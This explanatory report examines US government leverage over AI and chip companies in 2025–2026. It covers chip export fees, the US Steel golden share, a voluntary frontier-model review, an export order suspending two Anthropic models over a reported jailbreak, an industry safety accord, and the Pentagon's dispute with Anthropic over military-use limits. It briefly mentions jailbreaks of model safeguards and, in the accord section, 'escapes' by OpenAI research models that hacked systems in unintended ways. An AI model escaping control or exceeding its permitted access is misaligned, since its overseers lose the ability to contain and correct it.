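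Trump imposed the duty on 14 January 2026 in a proclamation published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He cited America's dependence on foreign chips as the reason, but exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, public services and any other use that the commerce secretary decides will strengthen the domestic supply chain. The clauses that impose the duty do not mention export licences, which makes it easier for the government to deny that it is charging a licence fee. But Dong points out that the arrangement strengthens the argument about export taxes, because the chips now leave from American soil.

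The government also chose the customers. Nvidia's licences were for specific Chinese companies, and AsiaOne reports that Washington approved ten, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Taking a share of the revenue does not direct Nvidia, because the company can still decide what to build and whom to serve. Picking the buyers comes closer to directing it, although an office that controls exports has to consider who will receive them.

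The US government earned little from these arrangements at first, because China was blocking the chips as well. Nvidia reported that it had been unable to sell its H20 stock, and that H200 shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales rose to $2.4 billion the following quarter. The duty would have come to about $600 million if it applied to that full amount. In November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no plans to resume.

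### The golden share in US Steel

American presidents can block a foreign takeover that threatens national security. In late 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel offered nearly $15 billion for US Steel. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) reports that the previous administration had blocked the deal and that Trump had campaigned on doing the same. He allowed it in June 2025, after the companies agreed to give the government a "golden share", a share with special rights over the company's decisions.

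Fortune (2025) and Nation Thailand's *"Golden Share" to help US Steel keep its name, Lutnick says* (2025) list decisions that now need the president's consent. Without it, US Steel cannot:

- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or change its name
- move production or jobs out of the United States
- close or idle plants before certain dates
- reduce, cancel or delay a promised investment of $14 billion.

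According to Spotlight PA (2025), US Steel's charter requires the written consent of Donald J. Trump or his designee while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The charter names Trump, although the White House said the share belonged to whoever was president. In November 2025 Trump used another right attached to the share to appoint a Commerce Department lawyer to the company's board. Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, describes the share as a way to oversee the company's activities and make sure it keeps its American plants running.

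The president's original veto covered one transaction. In exchange for not using it, he got vetoes over the company's later decisions, which he can use without another takeover bid. Formally, these are still powers to block, because the company proposes a change and the president accepts or refuses. But refusing to let a company close a steel plant amounts to ordering it to keep the plant open. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) reports that Trump used the golden share to halt a planned shutdown in Granite City, Illinois.

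A veto over stopping an activity is very different from a veto over starting one. If an AI developer needed an overseer's permission to release a model, the overseer could keep the model off the market, but if it needed permission to withdraw a model, the overseer could force the developer to keep offering it to customers.

| | Chip exports | US Steel |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could lawfully block | The sale of controlled chips to China | A foreign takeover that threatened national security |
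| What it obtained or asked for | A 15% share of H20 revenue, then a 25% duty on H200s; a choice of buyers | A board seat and vetoes over closures, investment, jobs, headquarters and name |
| How it asked | First informally, then through a licence condition and an import duty | In an agreement and the company's charter |

### When is a condition unconstitutional?

American courts limit some of these trades through the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, which says the government may not make a person give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it could have refused altogether. In 2013, for example, the Supreme Court held that the government could not require American groups that received money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Although the government did not have to fund the groups, it could not use the money to dictate what they said they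 believed.

The rules for building permits are more precise. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The commission said the new house would block the public's view of the sea from the road, and approved it on condition that the family let people walk along their part of the beach. The Supreme Court accepted that protecting the view might justify refusing the permit. But letting people already on the beach walk across it would not help anyone on the road see the sea. A condition needs an "essential nexus", or close connection, with the harm that would justify a refusal.

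*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that the condition must be roughly proportional to the harm. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court applied both tests to demands for money and to cases where the owner rejects the condition and officials then refuse the permit.

If the same tests applied to AI, an overseer worried about pathogens could ask for a filter on biology answers but not for a tenth of the developer's revenue, because the payment would not make anyone safer from pathogens. The tests would give a mixed result for the golden share. Keeping steel plants open is plausibly connected to national security, but it is hard to see how keeping the company's name is.

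However, courts might well not apply these tests to AI. *Nollan* and the later cases protect landowners from having to hand over property without compensation. A company has no comparable constitutional right to export chips or buy a steelmaker. Judges also tend to defer to the president on national security. Dong's argument about the chips relies instead on the ban on licence fees and the limits on taxation, which are clearer.

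### Why do companies seldom sue?

A company that gets a court to strike down a condition on its licence may still lose the licence. Suppose a chip company could get a licence to sell $1 billion of chips in China if it paid the government 15% of the revenue. It would keep $850 million. If it sued instead and a court struck down the payment, officials might find a security reason to refuse the licence, and the company would sell nothing. It would also need the same office's approval for its next chip. AI developers are in much the same position where each new model needs a review, because they release models so often.

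Some companies may even welcome the condition. Nippon Steel cared more about buying US Steel than about avoiding the golden share, and a lawsuit might have reopened the deal. Nvidia has warned investors that a request for a share of its revenue could lead to litigation, but it sees a lawsuit as another cost of the arrangement.

Other people can sue if the condition harms them. Dong's list includes competing chipmakers, AI companies whose Chinese rivals would get better chips, American customers who might have to wait longer for their own, and states that would lose tax revenue. The Chinese buyers could probably sue too, but she expects they would much rather pay. The challenge to the FDA over emergency contraception also had to come from outsiders. But many of the American companies on Dong's list have export licences or government contracts of their own to protect, so they may also be reluctant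 to sue.

### The case for conditions

Without the power to set conditions, a regulator would have to refuse some products that it could otherwise approve. Suppose that in the example the developer has built a model for release at 9 and the regulator must accept or refuse it as it is. The regulator will refuse, because 9 is further from its ideal than 2 is. If it can instead approve the model on condition that the developer limits the release to 6, the outcome will be 1 point from the regulator's ideal instead of 3, and 3 points from the developer's instead of 7. The public also gets a better model than the old one.

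Conditions can work like this in practice. The FDA can approve a risky drug with restrictions on its use, and the inspection requirement for H200 chips at least lets officials check what is leaving the country. Defenders of the golden share can say that it rescued a takeover the previous administration had blocked, along with a $14 billion investment. If Trump would otherwise have blocked the takeover for good reasons, and the conditions dealt with those reasons, both the companies and the public may be better off.

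This defence depends on what the overseer would have done if it could not attach conditions. If it would have refused because of a real danger, a condition that reduces the danger makes approval possible, but if it would have approved anyway, the condition only takes something from the company. Outsiders can rarely tell which is the case, and an official who wants a concession has an incentive to say that the overseer would have refused.

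The overseer may also be able to decide what needs permission. Nvidia could sell the H20 chip in China without a licence until April 2025, and four months later officials wanted a share of the revenue in exchange for allowing the sales again. Even if nobody planned this, an agency that gains from granting exceptions has a reason to forbid more than safety requires.

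## What happened when the US government began reviewing AI models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. Ten days later it blocked two models that Anthropic had already released, then lifted the block after the company promised to cooperate on future models. By mid-July, CNBC had reported that officials were deciding which companies could use the most capable new models. The White House denied this. Without a new law, officials relied on older export powers and on companies agreeing to their requests.

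### A voluntary review

President Trump cancelled the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI at the start of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some developers let officials test their models anyway. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to early testing by the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

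Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model", which depends on how good the model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified set of tests.
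2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government would see a model first, those partners next and the public last. A separate clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

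By the four tests that distinguish a power to block from a power to direct, the review gives officials less than a power to block. The developer proposes the release and can go ahead if officials stay silent, or even if they object. The process doesn't let officials prescribe what a model is for. Only the third step comes close to directing, because officials help pick the first users.

The government had a sensible reason to want a say in who got early access to models. The order also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get tools to defend their computers, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A company left to itself might well offer early access to its largest customers instead.

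The Congressional Research Service identified several ways the review could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. The order also created no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that thought officials had treated it unfairly could not sue under it.

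The disclaimer about licences applied only to the new review. The order did not change any agency's existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards. The company offered Fable to the general public and Mythos only to a limited group of users.

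At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone.

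Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, explained the decision to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). The bureau had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an additional export licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary licences, but Kessler said that they did not have to sign off on such a letter and that no interagency review had taken place.

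The government gave national security as its reason. Officials believed somebody had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and feared that hostile users would exploit it. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports a wider concern that military or intelligence agencies in China and Russia could misuse advanced models. The CIA director compared the most advanced models' abilities to nuclear weapons. Kessler told the committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the safeguards beforehand.

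The government's case is stronger than it first appears. If Fable is Mythos with more safeguards, anyone who gets past them may be able to use abilities that Anthropic itself had decided to keep from the public.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It said the technique it had seen was narrow and revealed minor, known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

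Anthropic also said that before the launch, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. According to the company, none had found a method that defeated the safeguards in general. It suspected that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, the same standard would stop essentially all new frontier models.

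Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that a letter sent under export law, without details, was nothing like such a process.

If Anthropic was right about the other models, withdrawing Fable removed little danger, because a veto over one developer achieves little once its rivals have released something similar. But Anthropic was defending its main product and could judge only the evidence it had seen. The government published no assessment for outsiders to compare with Anthropic's.

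Fable came back with a new classifier, a program that detects misuse, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). So Anthropic did have something to fix, and a safety order with a short deadline might have got it to do so while customers kept the model. Officials could reasonably reply that this would have left the model vulnerable to the technique until the fix was ready.

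The order of 12 June was a block, and in practice a recall. Anthropic had proposed the release, the models would have stayed in use if officials had done nothing, and the letter did not prescribe a purpose. The test about recipients is less clear-cut because the letter restricted access by nationality, which excluded ordinary users such as a nurse in Canada as well as foreign spies. Still, excluding a group on security grounds is different from choosing a company's customers, and after Anthropic switched the models off, no customer had access.

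### What did Anthropic promise?

In late June, the government began to choose who could receive a model. It let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to an approved group but kept the rest of the ban in place. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, but Sobhan describes it as a small number of American cybersecurity firms.

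Bove points out that this mirrored Anthropic's approach earlier in the year, when the company first released Mythos to a select group. Starting with people who defend computer systems is a reasonable precaution, whether the company or the government chooses it. But Anthropic had been free to add another hospital or bank to its original group, and now it needed the government's permission. Even if the company drew up the June list itself, the government could keep anyone off it.

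On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter that Reuters saw. According to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

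Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

The promises to deal with security risks and report malicious activity resemble safety orders. Both are closely connected to the danger the government cited for the ban, and neither affects what Anthropic builds or whom it serves. The promise about protocols goes further because it covers models that did not yet exist, whereas the ban covered two existing models. As with US Steel, the government gave up a single block in return for something lasting. Here it got cooperation on all the models' successors, but nothing like the control over plants and investment that the golden share provided.

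Under the executive order, a developer could decide for each model whether to share it with the government. But the department could now bring back the controls if Anthropic stopped cooperating. Lutnick had kept the kind of leverage that the FDA largely loses once it approves a drug, and "circumstances" could mean almost anything.

Bove reports that Anthropic also committed to let federal authorities test frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the work. According to Quartz (2026), the early access applies to future models that materially advance capabilities. The company began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale measures how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into a weapon and how easy it is to discover.

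In its statement on Fable's return, Anthropic (2026) argued that a shared standard would help developers decide which new findings to deal with first and describe risks consistently to officials. Such a standard would also have helped in June, when the company and the government had no agreed way to judge whether the reported flaw was serious.

Anthropic had reasons to promise so much. It was preparing to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could hinder that plan. Investors would have had to consider the risk of officials switching off its products again. Anthropic had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, so it also knew that a refusal could lead to an order.

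After the ban on 12 June 2026, Anthropic's models stayed off sale until officials acted, whereas previously officials had to intervene to stop a sale. Officials made this change for one company in an afternoon, by private letter. When Congress made a similar change for every new drug in 1962, it passed a law after public debate.

In response to the suspension, some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it showed why the European Union needed its own AI. If European governments fund rival models, the next American order will have less effect.

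### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved users, Semafor reported. OpenAI agreed to give the model only to vetted partners at first and delayed the full public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 June that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The public launch followed on 9 July, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

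The government was choosing recipients here, though by request and for about two weeks. OpenAI had proposed the release, and no official had ordered it to wait. There is a good argument for a short preview like this, because a model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and a head start lets defenders repair some flaws first. But officials did not need to approve individual users, since published security conditions could have served the same purpose.

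The executive order allowed OpenAI to refuse, but the Commerce Department had just shut down a competitor's best models. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

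Such a threat can make a voluntary review cheaper for a developer than skipping it. Suppose an early review costs $100 million in delayed sales, and withdrawing a model after launch would cost $600 million. The review is then cheaper if skipping it raises the chance of a forced withdrawal by more than one in six. Few companies would have thought the chance was that high in May. By July some probably did, although the review was still formally voluntary, as it had been on 2 June.

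Members of both parties raised concerns about the bureau's approach at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of through public rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models, but he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

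### Who chose the users after July?

The executive order had also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those found and help distribute fixes. The White House launched it in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. The order's description of the clearinghouse does not give it a role in deciding who may use a model.

On 17 July 2026, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest frontier models, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies for access. The government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future releases to selected partners. Until then, developers had made these choices themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and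 OpenAI through Daybreak.

A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' AI releases. The official told CNBC that developers choose whether to meet government experts or let them test a model, and that each company alone decides when and how widely to release its models.

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* concludes that if developers need approval for their lists of partners, the government has gained control over the distribution of frontier models without legislation or a regulatory agency. The claim that they need approval depends on anonymous sources, and an anonymous White House official denied it. The written evidence is mixed. The executive order provides for companies and officials to select partners together, without giving officials the final word, but the government had already approved users for Mythos 5 and asked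 to do so for GPT-5.6.

Both accounts could also be largely true. If no rule requires approval, an official can accurately say that companies make the decision, even while a company that remembers June treats a White House objection as a refusal. This makes informal threats hard to classify.

The table applies the four tests to the events of June and July.

| Step | Who proposed the release | If officials did nothing | Did they name purposes? | Did they name recipients? | What they were doing |
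|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Developer | Release goes ahead | No | Jointly, if the developer takes part | Offering a review |
| Ban on foreign users, 12 June | Anthropic | Models stay in use | No | Only by excluding foreigners | Blocking |
| Partial return of Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Model stays off | No | Yes | Choosing recipients |
| End of the ban, 30 June | Anthropic | Models stay off | No | No | Setting conditions |
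| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI | Release goes ahead | No | Yes, by request | Choosing recipients |
| Partner lists, if CNBC's sources are right | Developer | Partner gets no access | No | Yes | Choosing recipients |

The government's moves towards directive power consisted almost entirely of choosing who received the models. In these episodes it did not tell Anthropic or OpenAI what to build, though deciding that cyber defenders get access first favours one use of a model over others.

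Foreign competition limited what the government could achieve by controlling access. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one independent test. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called this concerning and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down". Restricting an American model to approved users can give defenders some time when that model is clearly ahead, but it cannot keep comparable abilities from people who can get them from a Chinese model.

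### The unpublished framework

The executive order's 60 days ended on 1 August. Three days later, officials met Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies in Washington to go through a draft of the review framework. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish it, so only companies that might take part would know the details.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and said the country could not regulate its most important technology with secret, voluntary rules. On 9 September a group of advocates asked Trump to release the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), supports the administration's efforts on AI but argues that a framework for reviewing frontier systems must be public. The next day CBS News reported that the White House had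 finalised the framework in August but still had not released it.

The framework was still secret in mid-October. The full title of *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. Conner asks which models it covers, who has access to the framework, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could directly affect safety, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. If the framework rules out such tests, a developer that joins the American review may lose experienced outside testers.

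The government has reasons to keep part of the framework secret. Publishing the hacking tests might help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. These reasons do not apply to the rules about who conducts a review, how long it may last, what officials may ask for and who can overrule them. Without seeing those rules, an outsider cannot tell whether the government treats two developers alike. A court reviewing a decision under this framework would also lack a published standard to compare it with, which the judge in the emergency contraception case had.

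The secrecy also makes the framework hard to classify. It might contain only the three voluntary steps in the executive order, or it might give officials the final say over partners, as CNBC's sources expected.

### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had described it as "morally binding", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

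The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An external auditor makes an independent assessment of them.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and receives the auditors' reports.

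The companies agreed to apply these safeguards to themselves, and each remains free to choose its products and customers. The accord does not let the government block those choices, since the auditors report to the company's board. But its controls are supposed to work during training and stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, a danger that reviews before release can miss. OpenAI's two escapes in 2026 both involved research models.

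Trump announced a task force on 4 October, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported. It had adopted a charter by the middle of the month, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met the six companies, and they agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

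| What each company should have | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Its own team watching over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum standards that those controls must meet | January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent board members (a target only) | January 2027 |

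The dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment to a board meeting is even weaker, because the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits each company only to "aim to" hold one. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone outside it knew whether its controls worked.

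The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a date. The government still has the export powers it used in June, and the companies know that. But using those powers to punish a company for hiring its auditor late would be hard to defend, since the delay would not make the company's models more dangerous to export.

### How later models were released

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day after the accord. It gave the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners and took part in the government's voluntary process (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). The company planned to expand access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers, but gave no timetable for a public release (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*).

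Google described the restriction as its own decision. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Google's chief AI architect as writing that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google could already reach defenders through its Fairwind Program, which offers advanced Gemini models to a trusted group of customers, government agencies and security partners, according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

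According to that account, the government was neither blocking Gemini 4 nor choosing its users. Google proposed a limited release and carried it out. It may have done so purely out of caution, or partly because it expected officials to object to anything wider. Either motive would have led to the same release, so the release alone can't show which it was. Waiting certainly hurt Google, whose previous flagship model was almost a year old. On 28 October it launched another version, Gemini 4 Carbon, which Deutscher (2026) calls its flagship in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*.

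Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which allow Anthropic to offer it to all users. Organisations that want Mythos for beneficial work in those fields can apply through Anthropic's own verification programmes.

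This looks much more like the arrangement before June than the one CNBC's sources predicted. Anyone may apply, and the company does the vetting. Anthropic had promised the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities, so officials may well have tested Fable 5.2 before its launch. Testing a model isn't the same as choosing its users, but it would make a great difference if officials can also veto applicants for Mythos.

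Because the framework is secret and the test for covered models is classified, outsiders depend on developers and officials to disclose how each review went. A customer can see that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is on sale, for example, but not whether officials examined it for a month, asked for changes or had no objection.

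## What happens when a government directs AI developers?

Governments have mostly directed AI developers for reasons other than safety. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic permit military uses that the company considered too dangerous, and punished it when it refused. The White House has told federal agencies to buy only politically neutral models, and the Chinese government steers the country's developers towards domestic chips. Developers can often refuse such demands in principle, but the consequences depend on what else the government can take away from them.

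### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The president can use the Defense Production Act to give American companies orders that they may not turn down. Congress passed it in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. Title I of the Act contains two powers:

- Under the priorities power, the president can require a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fulfil it before its other orders.
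- Under the allocation power, he can decide who gets materials, services and the use of facilities, and on what conditions.

Suppose an AI company has enough computing power for 100 large customers and already has 100. If the government places priority orders that take up 30 places, 30 existing customers have to wait. They cannot claim damages, because the Act protects a company that breaks a contract to obey it. Officials could also use an allocation order to reserve another 20 places for hospitals and power companies. The priorities power lets the government impose contracts, and the allocation power lets it choose recipients, so both are powers to direct.

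Under the Act, the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. A company that wilfully disobeys a valid order commits a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

Orders like these can protect people. In 2020 President Trump used the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators for Covid patients. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the Act could probably also cover the earlier example of a company that won't let water utilities use the only model able to find a weakness in their software.

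### Could the Act remove a model's limits?

It is much less clear that the Act could make an AI company drop its safety rules. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, analyzed this question in February, when the Pentagon was threatening to use the Act against Anthropic. The range of possible demands is very wide, and each needs its own legal analysis. Lawfare, which covers national security law, concentrates on two possible demands, that Anthropic provide the same model without the contract terms that restrict its use or that it retrain the model.

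The government has a better case for the first demand, because it would be ordering something that Anthropic already makes. Anthropic could answer that it has never sold a model for unrestricted use, so this would be a new product. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders give the company some support. A supplier may normally reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But the department can direct otherwise, and it is unsettled whether a ban on autonomous weapons counts as a term of sale.

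A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But courts might require clearer permission from Congress before letting officials redesign a company's AI, as they often do for decisions of great political or economic importance.

An expert quoted by Courthouse News said the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate a company's terms of service. Such an order might still be legal, but a judge would have no precedent for it. A court can also make a company delete a contract clause that rules out a particular use, but this would not make the company's model reliable enough for that use.

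### The two uses that Anthropic ruled out

Anthropic was an established military supplier before the dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

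Anthropic gave the military looser rules than its ordinary customers. These rules allowed, for instance, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

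Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, his main concern was that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. Claude might also collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

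Until then, the Pentagon was behaving like any large customer that wants better terms. Anthropic could refuse and lose the business, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the threats the same day.

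The two threats are hard to reconcile as judgements about safety, because if Claude was too risky for the military to use, it made little sense to force Anthropic to supply it. They fit together well as bargaining tactics, since both gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any commercial business with it. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act.

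These measures went far beyond cancelling a contract. The 2025 agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, at least 20 times as much. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. The Pentagon had used its position as a customer to threaten Anthropic's sales to other customers, which puts much more pressure on a company than taking its own business elsewhere.

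Officials still kept negotiating. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been handling the talks, wrote a memo that called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal.

### OpenAI takes the contract

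OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demands. OpenAI said its contract allowed the models to be used for any lawful purpose, but that it would run them in the cloud with its own safeguards. Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

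Amodei's verdict calls for some caution, because he was criticising a competitor that had just won his customer. Safeguards that OpenAI runs itself could in principle do more than Anthropic's limits, because they might detect or stop a forbidden use, which a contract clause cannot do. But if the Pentagon is allowed to use the models for anything lawful, it could object to a safeguard that stops a lawful use.

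The contract also limited what Anthropic's refusal could achieve. Anthropic kept its own model out of uses it thought unsafe, but the Pentagon could get a comparable model from a rival for those uses.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The word "veto" is accurate in one respect, because Anthropic claimed the power to block two kinds of use that others might propose and did not ask to choose the military's targets or plan its operations.

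The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed a brief for the government in one of the court cases. Its lawyer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

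The Pentagon had a practical worry too. Michael said that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on reaching a supplier by phone during an attack. According to Canadian Lawyer, the Pentagon also considered the limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered the same issues.

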